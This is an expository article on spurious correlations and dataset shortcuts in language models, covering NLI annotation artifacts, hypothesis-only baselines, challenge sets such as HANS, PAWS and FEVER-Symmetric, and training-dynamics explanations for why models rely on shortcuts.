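# Spurious correlations and dataset shortcuts in language models, and the methods that try to remove them

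## What a shortcut is and how test sets reveal one

In machine learning, a shortcut is a decision rule that works on a dataset because of how people made the data, and fails when the pattern it relies on is absent. Language models often learn shortcuts when trained on labelled examples. A model that has learned one can score well on the standard test for a task without doing the task. Debiasing methods are changes to the data, the training procedure or the model that are meant to prevent this.

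Natural language inference, the task of deciding how two sentences relate, provides a typical example. The first sentence, the premise, is "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock." The second, the hypothesis, is "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks." A system must decide whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves the matter open (neutral). A person reasons that someone who sells sticks takes money for them, and answers "contradiction". A model can reach the same answer without reading the premise by using the rule "if the hypothesis contains *not*, answer contradiction", because hypotheses with negation words are contradictions unusually often in the dataset this pair comes from. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) uses the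 pair as an illustration and reports that a simple classifier trained on hypotheses alone did far better than chance.

The rule fails easily. Another inference dataset pairs a premise about 8 million in emergency housing relief with a hypothesis that the money was "still not enough to solve the problem". The correct label is neutral, but the rule gives contradiction.

### Shortcuts, spurious correlations and biased features

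The word "not" is a biased feature here, meaning a feature that carries a spurious correlation. A spurious correlation is a link with the label that holds in the training data but is not part of the task. The survey *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (Du, He and colleagues, 2022) also lists biased features that are not single words, including the overlap of words between two texts, the position of an answer in a passage, and writing style.

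A correlation is a property of the data and a shortcut is a property of the model, so each needs its own evidence. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) calls a label *y* and an attribute *a* a spurious pair when P(Y = y | A = a) ≠ P(Y = y), that is, when knowing the attribute changes the probability of the label. In the inference dataset MNLI, the word "never" has an odds ratio of 2.86 for contradiction. Since about a third of MNLI pairs are contradictions, very roughly 59% of the pairs with "never" are contradictions. To test whether a model uses such a cue, *UNMASK* edits it out of examples while keeping the relation between the sentences the same, and measures how far the model's prediction moves. Two widely used language models, BERT (2018) and RoBERTa (2019), had trained on the same data, but BERT relied on nine of the ten candidate features and RoBERTa on six.

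Their formula covers any correlation, so it doesn't define which ones are spurious. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) take the strictest view, that no single feature in a test of language understanding should carry any information about the label. They count even "amazing" in a film review as spurious, because a competent reader knows that the word can appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence. They grant that a system built only to sort reviews would do well to use it. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replies that individual features almost always correlate with labels, so someone who knows the domain has to identify the harmful correlations.

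Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, offer a more usable distinction based on two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that the label would change if the feature were replaced by something else that fits the context. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example with a different label would produce the label in question. A director's name in a film review scores low on both, and a good model should ignore it. In an inference task, removing "not" from "The differential will not grow" leaves the label undetermined, so the negation is necessary, though it does not settle the label by itself. Word overlap is also necessary but not sufficient. For the best-known cues in this field, then, the aim has to be a model that uses the feature together with the rest of the input, rather than one that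 ignores it.

"Bias" in this literature means a misleading pattern in a dataset, not social prejudice. *FairFlow* (Cheng and Amiri, 2025), for instance, treats work on fairness and toxicity as a separate line of research with its own methods and benchmarks. The two senses can overlap, since a stereotype that predicts the label is also a biased feature. Gururangan and colleagues cite earlier work that found gender, racial and religious stereotypes in the hypotheses of an inference dataset.

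### Three tasks and their datasets

Most of the research uses a handful of datasets, and the way people produced each one explains its cues.

*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced SNLI, the older natural language inference dataset, with about 570,000 pairs. Paid online workers saw the caption of a photo, without the photo, and wrote one new caption that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. For "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions suggested "There are animals outdoors" as a true caption and "The pets are sitting on a couch" as a false one. A worker in a hurry can make a false caption by negating the original. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced MNLI, which has 433,000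 pairs and draws its premises from ten genres, including fiction, government reports and telephone calls. Its hypotheses came from much the same instructions and contain much the same cues. For example, the hypothesis "I didn't meet my first girlfriend until later" uses negation to contradict the premise "Met my first girlfriend that way". Replacing the workers with a language model does not remove the problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that classifiers can label hypotheses without seeing the premise, even when a language model wrote them.

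Paraphrase identification is the task of deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. The usual dataset is Quora Question Pairs (QQP), taken from a website where users answer each other's questions. Sharma, Graesser and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Language Understanding with the Quora Question Pairs Dataset*, count 404,290 labelled pairs, 37% of them duplicates, and note that some of the labels are subjective. The copy on Hugging Face includes the duplicate pair "What reasons would there be for Christopher Columbus be considered a villain?" and "Why was Christopher Columbus considered a villain?" These questions share most of their content words, and a model can use that overlap as a cue. QQP has only about 1,000 pairs made of the same words in a different order, and Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019), in *PAWS*, report that 80% of these are paraphrases. A model that learns to rely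 on shared words will therefore tend to treat "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?" as the same question.

Fact verification is the task of deciding whether evidence supports a claim. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018), in *FEVER*, had annotators alter sentences from Wikipedia to produce 185,445 claims, which annotators then labelled as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. For example, the sentence "Kauai is the oldest Hawaiian Island" refutes the claim that Fiji's largest island is Kauai. During trials, Thorne and colleagues noticed that most annotators found it hard to negate a claim other than by adding "not". They changed the interface to highlight such edits, but the pattern remained in the data. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, found that 83% of training claims containing "did not" are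 labelled refuted, compared with about a fifth of all training claims.

### How a model turns text into a label

Pretraining teaches a language model such as BERT to predict missing or following words in a large body of unlabelled text. Fine-tuning then continues the training on labelled examples of one task. Most debiasing methods from 2019 to 2024 change the fine-tuning stage. Modern assistants instead go through post-training, which uses example answers, preferences or rewards to turn a pretrained model into an assistant. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) reports that current large models still take shortcuts, relying on spurious links between sentence structure and subject area.

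For each input, a classifier produces one number per label, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the logits for contradiction, neutral and entailment are 2, 0 and 0. Softmax gives probabilities of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. Training adjusts the model to lower the cross-entropy loss, which for a single example is $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the correct label. If the correct label is contradiction, the loss is 0.24. If it is neutral, the loss is 2.24. A model that assigns each label a probability of one third has a loss of 1.10 whatever the correct label is, so a confident prediction reduces the loss when it is right and increases it substantially when it is wrong.

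This formula doesn't account for how the model arrived at 0.79, so the loss is the same whether it compared two sentences or detected the word "not", which is generally easier to learn.

### Four kinds of test set

Researchers normally train a model on a random part of a dataset and measure its accuracy on the rest. This in-domain test set shows whether the model has memorised its training examples, but not whether it uses a shortcut, because "the shortcut is equally present in both splits" (*When Benchmarks Mislead*, 2026).

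In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) show this with a toy experiment in which they trained a small network to tell images of stars from images of moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A network could classify these images by at least three features, which are shape, the number of white pixels (moons are smaller) and location. People would call shape the right answer, but the training data gives no reason to prefer it. All three rules also work on new images from the same source, so a test score on those images can't show which rule the network learned. When Geirhos and colleagues moved the objects around, the network fell to random guessing, which showed that it had learned location.

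Finding a shortcut in text also requires a test on which the intended rule and the shortcut give different answers. Cheng and Amiri report four kinds of score, and their choices for MNLI and QQP are typical.

| Test set | Source of the examples | State of the cue | For MNLI | For QQP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-domain | Same source as the training data | Unchanged | MNLI's own held-out pairs | QQP's own held-out pairs |
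| Hard | In-domain examples that a shortcut gets wrong, either picked out or made by modification | Misleading | Stress test | Stress test |
| Out-of-domain | Another source or construction | Absent or reversed | HANS | PAWS |
| Transfer | Another ordinary dataset for the task | Often unknown | SNLI | MRPC |

A stress test is a hard test set that researchers make by modifying examples. HANS and PAWS contain sentence pairs with high word overlap and differing labels. MRPC is an older paraphrase dataset.

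A hard test set can be a subset of the in-domain one. Gururangan and colleagues built theirs by keeping the test pairs that their hypothesis-only classifier got wrong. They added no text and changed no labels, so a model that fails on those pairs is failing on the kind of data it was trained to handle. Because the hard pairs are also part of the in-domain set, scores on the two sets are not independent.

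A test set drawn from a new source can still contain the cue. MNLI has a "mismatched" test set from five genres that are absent from its training data, and some papers call it out-of-domain. The hypothesis-only classifier did almost as well on these genres as on the familiar ones, because workers wrote the hypotheses for both under the same kind of instructions. SNLI may have the same problem as a transfer test for models trained on MNLI. A good transfer score shows that a model can handle different text, but the model may still be relying on the shortcut.

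### The arithmetic of a drop

Suppose a test set has 1,000 pairs and, for simplicity, two labels, contradiction and no contradiction. Half of the hypotheses contain "not". This cue agrees with the label in 900 pairs: 450 contradictions contain the word, and 450 other pairs lack it. A model that answers from the cue alone gets these 900 pairs right and the other 100 wrong, so its accuracy is 90%.

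- In-domain, it gets 900 of 1,000 right, or 90%.
- On a set where the cue is balanced, so that "not" appears equally often with each label, it gets 50%, the same as a coin toss.
- On the 100 pairs that the cue misleads, it gets 0%.

The rule is the same in all three cases, and only the mix of examples changes. The last figure is the most informative, because a model that had learned nothing would still get about half of those pairs right. A score well below chance suggests that the model is following a wrong rule.

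Real models combine cues with some ability to do the task, and in-domain accuracy can then rank them in the wrong order. With the same 1,000 pairs, in-domain accuracy is 0.9 times the accuracy where the cue agrees plus 0.1 times the accuracy where it misleads. Say model A gets 98% of the first group and 40% of the second right, while model B gets 91% of both. A scores higher in-domain, 92.2% to 91%, but B scores higher on the balanced set, 91% to 69%. Gaining ten points on the misleading pairs raises in-domain accuracy by only one point, and losing slightly more than one point on the other 900 cancels that gain.

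A high score on a hard test set can also mislead if nobody checks the other scores. A model that reversed the shortcut, always answering "not a contradiction" when the hypothesis contains *not*, would get 100% on the misleading pairs, 50% on the balanced set and 10% in-domain.

Actual cues are less clear-cut than this one. Gururangan and colleagues stress that even the most predictive words are not very frequent, so a model's in-domain accuracy gains come from many small cues, and no single test removes them all. It is also difficult to change only the cue. Joshi and colleagues point out that keeping "not" in a sentence while changing the label requires changing other words, and a model may then fail because the new construction was rare in its training data.

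## 2017 to 2019: The tests that exposed shortcuts

By early 2018 the best published systems labelled about 89% of SNLI's test pairs correctly and more than 80% of MNLI's. Guessing gets about a third right on either. There was already some reason to doubt such scores, from work on the Story Cloze task, in which a system reads a four-sentence story and chooses between two endings. In 2017 Schwartz and colleagues got the best result on that task with a simple classifier that ignored the story and used only the writing style of the endings. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues applied the same idea to inference in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018), as did Gururangan and colleagues at about the same time.

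### Hiding the premise

Both groups trained a classifier on hypotheses alone. Without the premise, the classifier should have little evidence for the correct label, so it should score about as well as always giving the most common label (the majority baseline). Gururangan and colleagues used fastText, an off-the-shelf program that treats a text as an unordered collection of words and two-word sequences. Poliak and colleagues used a neural network that reads the words in order.

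| Data | Majority baseline | fastText, hypothesis only | Neural network, hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| MNLI, familiar genres | 35.4% | 53.9% | 55.5% |
| MNLI, new genres | 35.2% | 52.3% | 55.2% |

The neural network gained little from reading word order, which suggests that most of the cues are single words and short phrases.

Poliak and colleagues ran their network on ten datasets. It beat the majority baseline on six and gave the most common label every time on the other four. The margins were largest on SNLI and MNLI, where workers wrote the hypotheses, but datasets made in other ways can contain cues too. On one dataset that researchers had generated automatically from existing linguistic annotations, the network got 86.6% without the premise, compared with 80.6% for the best published system that used it.

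A model may score well on hypotheses alone because it recognises that some statements are implausible whatever the premise, which is part of understanding language. Schuster and colleagues tested this explanation on FEVER, where the claim serves as the hypothesis. They trained a claim-only network twice, once with word representations learned from a large body of other text, which carry some knowledge of the world, and once with random ones. Accuracy was 57.3% with the learned representations and 54.1% with the random ones, against a baseline of 33.3%. Knowledge from outside FEVER therefore explains only a small part of the improvement over the baseline.

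Dataset builders still use this check. *Lost in Translation, Found in Other Benchmarks* (2026) describes a Hebrew inference dataset validated with four methods, one of which was a hypothesis-only classifier.

### The words that gave labels away

To find the cues, Gururangan and colleagues computed the pointwise mutual information between each word $w$ and each label $c$:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(w, c) = \log \frac{p(w, c)}{p(w)\,p(c)}$$

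This value is zero when the word and the label are unrelated, and positive when they occur together more often than by chance. Rare words can get extreme values by accident, so Gururangan and colleagues added 100 to every count, which moves the values for rare words towards zero. Schuster and colleagues addressed the same problem on FEVER by multiplying the logarithm by $p(w, c)$, so that a phrase ranks high only if it is both predictive and common. By that measure, "did not" is the strongest cue for a refuted claim. "Yet to" is more reliable, with 90% of its uses in refuted claims, but ranks second because it is rarer.

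The words at the top of the SNLI and MNLI lists show how workers handled a repetitive job. To write a sentence that was definitely true, they made the premise vaguer, changing a dog to an "animal", a guitar to an "instrument" and an exact number to "some" or "at least". To write one that might be true, they added a plausible detail, so "tall", "sad", "favorite" and "because" are associated with the neutral label. To write a false one, they used "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing", or chose a word such as "sleeping" that conflicts with almost any photo of people doing things. "Cat" is a sign of contradiction in SNLI, probably because so many photos showed dogs.

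SNLI's instructions to annotators may have encouraged some of these patterns. The words "animal" and "outdoors", which resemble the wording of the sample true caption, are among the five words most indicative of entailment in the dataset. The sample neutral caption, "Some puppies are running to catch a stick", ends with a purpose clause, and such clauses became a sign of neutral hypotheses.

Hypothesis length is also a cue to the label. In SNLI, the median neutral hypothesis has nine words or punctuation marks, while 60% of entailed ones have seven or fewer. Many workers seem to have written entailed hypotheses by deleting words from the premise. For 8.8% of entailed hypotheses in SNLI, every word also appears in the premise, compared with 0.2% of other hypotheses.

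### Easy and hard pairs

None of this proves that the leading systems used these cues, since they could also read the premise. Gururangan and colleagues therefore trained three strong models on full pairs and scored them separately on the pairs that fastText had got right (the easy set) and wrong (the hard set). The best model, DIIN, got 93.4% of the easy SNLI pairs right and 72.7% of the hard ones. On MNLI's familiar genres, it got 87.6% and 64.1%. The two weaker models had larger gaps between the easy and hard sets.

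A model that ignored the cues would score about the same on both sets if the pairs were otherwise equally difficult, but they may not be. For example, a pair with a wrong label is more likely to end up in the hard set, where even a perfect reader would be marked wrong. The gap therefore probably overestimates how much the models relied on these cues. FastText also never saw the premise, so the hard set excludes only pairs that it could classify from cues in the hypothesis, not those that could be solved with cues that depend on comparing the two sentences.

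### Stress tests

For *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (2018), Naik, Ravichander and colleagues read 100 MNLI pairs that a leading system, by Nie and Bansal, had labelled wrongly, and sorted them by likely cause. Word overlap was the largest group, at 29%. In these pairs, the two sentences typically shared many words and the system wrongly answered "entailment". Negation words accounted for another 13%. The researchers then generated thousands of pairs for each of six kinds of difficulty and used them to test six models, including Nie and Bansal's and a simple baseline network.

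| Test | How the pairs were made | Nie and Bansal | Baseline network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MNLI | Unmodified | 74.2% | 70.2% |
| Antonyms | One word replaced by its opposite: "I love the Cinderella story" / "I hate the Cinderella story" | 15.1% | 13.2% |
| Numbers | New pairs from maths problems, with quantities changed | 21.2% | 31.3% |
| Word overlap | "and true is true" added to the hypothesis | 47.2% | 57.0% |
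| Negation | "and false is not true" added to the hypothesis | 39.5% | 51.4% |
| Length mismatch | "and true is true" added five times to the premise | 48.2% | 49.7% |
| Spelling | One word of the hypothesis misspelt | 51.1% | 65.0% |

The added phrases are true in every situation, so adding them doesn't change the correct label. Of the six systems, Nie and Bansal's scored highest on ordinary MNLI but did worse than the simple baseline on every test except antonyms.

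The antonym result is the easiest to interpret because the two sentences differ by only one word and the correct answer is always "contradiction". About 86% of the models' errors were "entailment", and five of the six models scored far below chance, as one would expect if they treated shared words as a sign of entailment.

The negation test lowered accuracy by about 23 points on average, but apparently more by reducing word overlap than by adding "not". When Naik and colleagues examined the errors, they found that the models had started answering "neutral" too often. Wrong "contradiction" answers, which would be expected to rise if models treated "not" as a sign of contradiction, did not increase. This is probably because the added phrase also contains "false", "is" and "true", none of which need appear in the premise, so it reduced the share of words that the two sentences had in common.

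The strange wording of the test sentences may also have caused part of the drop in accuracy, even though people could still do the task. When Naik and colleagues asked annotators to label modified pairs, the annotators agreed with the original label 91% of the time on the word overlap test and 85% on length mismatch, about as often as people agree on ordinary MNLI pairs. Later models did better on some of the tests. *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) reports almost normal accuracy on length mismatch for models of BERT's generation, but they remained fragile when the added phrase contained strong negation words.

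### HANS

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) avoided odd phrases by writing new pairs in plain English. They identified three rules that a model might have learned from MNLI and, for each one, wrote pairs on which it gives the wrong answer. The lexical overlap heuristic assumes that a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words. This gives the right answer when the premise is "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis is "The actor paid the judge". The subsequence heuristic assumes that a premise entails any unbroken run of its words. The constituent heuristic assumes that a premise entails any complete phrase or clause within it. Each rule is a special case of the one before.

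The resulting test set, HANS, has 30,000 pairs, half of them entailed. It uses two labels, so a model's "neutral" and "contradiction" answers both count as "not entailed", and chance accuracy is 50%. BERT, fine-tuned on MNLI, scored 84% on MNLI's own test set. Its scores on HANS were as follows:

| Heuristic | A pair on which it fails | BERT, entailed pairs | BERT, non-entailed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
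| Lexical overlap | "The doctor was paid by the actor." / "The doctor paid the actor." | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | "The doctor near the actor danced." / "The actor danced." | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | "If the artist slept, the actor ran." / "The artist slept." | 98% | 16% |

The columns show that BERT answered "entailment" nearly every time, although its average of about 55% across the six scores might suggest guessing. The three older models in the experiment also answered "entailment" nearly every time, and two of them correctly classified no more than 3% of the non-entailed pairs in any category.

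McCoy and colleagues also checked whether the pairs were too difficult. Three linguists who had not seen HANS got 97% right. Online workers got 76%, not counting the many who failed simple control questions. Workers from the same population had scored 92% on MNLI, so HANS is harder for people as well. However, the HANS workers did about equally well on entailed and non-entailed pairs (75% and 77%), so their mistakes did not come from these rules.

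BERT did not always follow the rules. It correctly classified 39% of one type of non-entailed pair, such as "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" paired with "The actor saw the doctor", but none of those that swap subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" paired with "The lawyer called the judge". HANS also covers a narrow range of sentences for its size, because its pairs come from 30 templates with 1,000 examples each. Scores can vary a lot between training runs of the same model, and Ravuru and Srivastava report 9.5%, plus or minus 9.8, for BERT on the non-entailed overlap pairs.

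### PAWS and FEVER-Symmetric

Testing for the overlap cue in paraphrase data similarly requires pairs that share their words but differ in meaning. Zhang and colleagues made such pairs for PAWS by scrambling real sentences. Software first labelled each word by its grammatical type, or as the name of a person, place or organisation. A language model then refilled the same sequence of types using only the original words, with a search for the most natural result that differed from the original. "Flights from New York to Florida" could become "Flights from Florida to New York". People corrected or rejected clumsy sentences, five raters judged each pair, and Zhang and colleagues kept the pairs on which at least four agreed.

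BERT trained on QQP scored 90.5% on QQP's test set and 33.5% on the PAWS pairs made from Quora questions. Only about 31% of those pairs are paraphrases, so BERT barely beat the score a model would get by always answering "paraphrase". Always answering "not a paraphrase" would score about 69%. The part of PAWS made from Wikipedia sentences is closer to balanced, with 44% paraphrases, because Zhang and colleagues also translated sentences into German and back, which tends to reorder the words and keep the meaning.

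For fact verification, the shortcut is a cue in the claim itself. Schuster and colleagues found that BERT could label 61.7% of FEVER's claims correctly without any evidence. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) reports a similar 61.5% for RoBERTa from the claim alone, rising to 88.9% with the evidence.

To make the claim useless by itself, Schuster and colleagues took a claim with its evidence and wrote a second claim and second piece of evidence that state a contrary fact. Crossing them gives four pairs:

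| | Evidence: Tim Roth is an English actor and director | Evidence: Tim Roth is an American actor and director |
|---|---|---|
| Claim: "Tim Roth is an English actor." | Supported | Refuted |
| Claim: "Tim Roth is an American actor." | Refuted | Supported |

Every claim appears once with each label, and so does every piece of evidence. Any rule based on only the claim or only the evidence therefore scores exactly 50% accuracy. This guarantee is stronger than the hard split's because it doesn't depend on a particular classifier having found the cues.

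The symmetric set has 956 pairs, built from 239 originals. BERT's accuracy fell from 86.2% on ordinary supported and refuted FEVER claims to 58.3%, and the best system from the original FEVER competition fell from 81.8% to 58.7%. In a separate experiment, *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) reports 85.6% and 55.1% for BERT. Give-away phrases may not explain the whole drop. Half of the evidence in the set is invented, and much of that half is false. BERT's pretraining text included Wikipedia, so it may have learned facts such as Tim Roth being English and answered from those instead of from the evidence. That would also be failing the task, but a debiasing method aimed at phrases like "did not" would not fix it.

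### How newer models score

BERT's results on these tests date from 2019. Larger models do much better on HANS, though the published scores are for models well behind the best of 2026. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025), Min, Yang and Wein prompted GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, without examples. It got 82% on HANS and 91% on MNLI, compared with 52% and 84% for their fine-tuned BERT.

Fine-tuned models of moderate size still show the old pattern. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) reports results for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B after ordinary fine-tuning. Both scored at least 92% on MNLI and over 99% on the entailed HANS pairs, but only 39% and 45% on the non-entailed pairs. Those last scores are far above BERT's 4% to 16% but still below chance. GPT-4o did better, perhaps partly because it had no such fine-tuning, but the models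 differ in too many other ways for the comparison to confirm this.

Comparable PAWS scores for models from 2025 and 2026 are hard to find, and BERT's scores on PAWS and FEVER-Symmetric are weak evidence of how current models would perform.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (November 2026) gives more recent evidence for cues in the hypothesis. They repeated the easy and hard split with their own hypothesis-only classifier. OLMo 3 32B, an open model prompted without fine-tuning, labelled 93.6% of the easy MNLI pairs and 87.4% of the hard ones correctly. The gap was about 6 points, compared with 23.5 for DIIN in 2018.

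They also removed all nouns from the sentences and measured how much of its above-chance accuracy each model kept. On a task with three labels, a model that falls from 90% to 73% has kept 70%. OLMo 3 32B kept 70% on MNLI but only 19% on ANLI. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) introduced ANLI, for which annotators wrote hypotheses meant to fool strong models, and hypothesis-only classifiers do poorly on it. One possible explanation for the gap is that the models had seen MNLI during pretraining. To rule this out, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis had two other language models write new pairs from Wikipedia text that appeared after 1 September 2026, some following MNLI's instructions and some avoiding its best-known cues. Without nouns, all eight models in the study kept more of their above-chance accuracy on the MNLI-style pairs (50% to 75%) than on the others (37% to 57%). When only nouns and verbs remained,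 which removes words such as "not" and "never", all seven models tested kept more on the pairs that avoided the cues.

On intact pairs without the cues, the same eight models scored between 93% and 98%. These figures are rough because the pairs are easier than MNLI's and most had only one human annotator. The results suggest that models of this generation can use the old cues when little else is left in the sentence, but can usually answer correctly without them when the sentence is intact. Researchers have since built other shortcut tests for prompted models, using different cues.

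## Why training settles on shortcuts, and what changing the data can do

Networks learn shortcuts even when the proper evidence determines every label. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of networks trained to say whether the person in a celebrity photo has blond hair. The hair in the picture always gives the answer, yet the networks also rely on the person's gender. In other datasets, a shortcut can add information. If annotators mislabelled some pairs, a model that also uses the word "not" may predict the training labels slightly better than one that ignores it. But gender adds no information about the labels in the photos, so something in the training procedure must favour the shortcut.

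### One step of gradient descent

Gradient descent trains these models by repeatedly adjusting their weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. It tends to settle on shortcuts even in logistic regression, a model that multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and takes the sign of the sum as its answer.

Let the label $y$ be +1 or −1, and give the model two features. The task feature has size 1 and always has the same sign as the label. The shortcut feature has size 3 and matches the sign of the label in 90% of training examples. Size matters because the same change in weight has three times the effect on the output when the feature is three times as large. Each step changes the weights by

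$$\Delta w = \eta \times \text{average of } (1 - p_y)\, y\, x$$

where $x$ stands for the features, $p_y$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct label, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. When all weights are zero, the model gives each label a probability of one half, so every example counts equally and only the average of $yx$ matters.

| Feature | Size | Agrees with the label | Average of $yx$ | Weight after one step, with $\eta = 0.1$ |
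|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 3 | 90% | 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 2.4 | 0.12 |
| Task | 1 | 100% | 1 | 0.05 |

The weights start in the ratio 2.4 to 1. When the two features agree, the sum is 0.36 + 0.05 = 0.41 in favour of the correct label. When they conflict, the sum is 0.05 − 0.36 = −0.31, and the model gets the example wrong. After one step, the model therefore follows the shortcut on every example and is 90% accurate, although a perfect feature was available.

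This result depends on the shortcut's size. If both features had size 1, the shortcut's weight and the task feature's weight would start in the ratio 0.8 to 1, and the task feature would determine the prediction whenever the two disagreed.

### What longer training changes

As training continues, the factor $1 - p_y$ shrinks for examples that the model already gets right with confidence and stays large for the exceptions, so the exceptions have a growing influence on the weights. In this example, with a learning rate of 0.1, the model starts to classify the exceptions correctly after roughly 100 steps.

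The shortcut still affects the output long after that. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, analyse the same kind of two-feature model and prove that the shortcut's contribution, relative to the task feature's, fades only in proportion to $1/\ln t$, where $t$ is training time. Halving it means squaring the training time, for example from 100 to 10,000. It also fades more slowly when the spurious correlation is stronger. To test for the effect in neural networks, they took image datasets in which a spurious feature was balanced and copied the examples where it agreed with the label until these outnumbered the others ten to one. The copies added no new information, but networks trained on the resulting datasets relied more on the spurious feature.

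With more features, even unlimited training may not help. Puli and colleagues used a shortcut of size 10, added 298 noise features, and trained a model on 1,000 examples for 50,000 passes. The model classified every training example correctly, but scored below 40% on new examples in which the shortcut usually pointed to the wrong label. It had used the shortcut to classify most of the training examples and memorised the exceptions by their noise features.

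This happens because, when several solutions fit the data, gradient descent on this kind of loss tends towards the one with the smallest weights that put every training example at least a fixed distance on the correct side of the boundary (the maximum-margin solution). A large shortcut feature needs only a small weight. The roughly 100 exceptions each have their own random noise pattern, and with 298 noise features, a small set of weights can pick them out with little effect on the other examples. Using the shortcut and memorising the exceptions therefore takes less total weight than using the task feature. Nagarajan and colleagues found a related pattern in images of handwritten digits, where larger training sets needed larger weights. Using a shortcut for most examples and the proper features only for the exceptions therefore takes smaller weights than fitting every example with the proper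 features.

### Simplicity bias and gradient starvation

In these examples the two features are equally simple and differ in size. Usually the shortcut is also simpler, since detecting "not" takes less computation than comparing two sentences. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measure a feature's simplicity by how few straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the labels using that feature. They built images by placing a handwritten digit above a photo, with a zero always above a car and a one always above a truck. Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy using only the digits. Swapping the photos at random did not change their answers, although one of these networks could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when given only the photos.

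This preference can lower accuracy even on the in-domain test set. In another of their experiments, one simple feature allowed 95% accuracy, while many complex features each allowed 100%. Networks trained on the complex features alone reached 100%, but when the simple feature was present, they used only that and stayed at about 95%. Averaging several networks did not help. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) later defined the effect rigorously for networks with a single hidden layer.

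Gradient starvation is an explanation of why a network that has learned one feature often fails to learn others. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) coined the term to describe how frequent features slow down the learning of rarer ones. Once a feature lets the model classify an example confidently, $1 - p_y$ is close to zero, where $p_y$ is the probability the model gives the correct class. The example then has almost no further effect on the weights, so the model does not learn the other useful features in it. Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, showed this with two classes of points in a plane that only a curved boundary could separate. When they moved the points slightly so that a straight line could just separate the classes, the network used the horizontal position and ignored the vertical one. Longer training and several standard changes to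 the training procedure made no difference.

Their remedy, spectral decoupling, penalizes the square of the model's output to stop confidence on easy examples from growing without limit. Puli and colleagues confirm that it works on their own example but dispute the explanation, because the example does not meet the starvation theory's assumptions. They argue that the penalty works because it pushes all examples towards the same margin, which a model cannot achieve with a feature that is sometimes wrong. They also point out that simplicity bias cannot explain a preference between two equally simple features. In a test on toxic online comments, where mentions of certain groups are a biased feature, the penalty raised accuracy on the worst-performing group of comments from 60.1% to 69.9%.

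These explanations are compatible, since a feature can be large, simple and frequent at once. Most of the evidence comes from small models and images, but Du and colleagues cite work in which reading comprehension models learned the shortcut within the first few training iterations, as all of these explanations would predict.

### What a few counterexamples can do

Large datasets usually contain some examples that contradict the shortcut. In 727 MNLI training pairs, about one in 540, every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise, but the premise does not entail the hypothesis. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) examines whether models learn from such counterexamples.

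They fine-tuned models on MNLI for up to 20 passes instead of the usual three or four. BERT scored 62.5% on HANS, compared with 53.8% in earlier work, and RoBERTa-large scored 77.1%. A network with BERT's architecture but no pretraining scored 49.9%, about chance. Accuracy on MNLI levelled off after about three passes, while accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. As in the logistic regression example, the model fits the exceptions late, so a researcher who stops training when in-domain accuracy levels off stops before the model has learned them.

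To test whether the counterexamples caused the improvement, Tu and colleagues removed non-entailed pairs from MNLI, starting with those with the highest word overlap. With 6.4% removed, most pretrained models fell to about chance on HANS. Removing the same number of random pairs had no such effect. Pretraining had therefore enabled the models to learn from a few counterexamples, but they still needed those examples. Puli's linear model, by contrast, could only memorise its exceptions. Tu and colleagues leave open why the pretrained models do not overfit, but perhaps pretraining already provides features for grammar and word order that fit the exceptions better than noise does.

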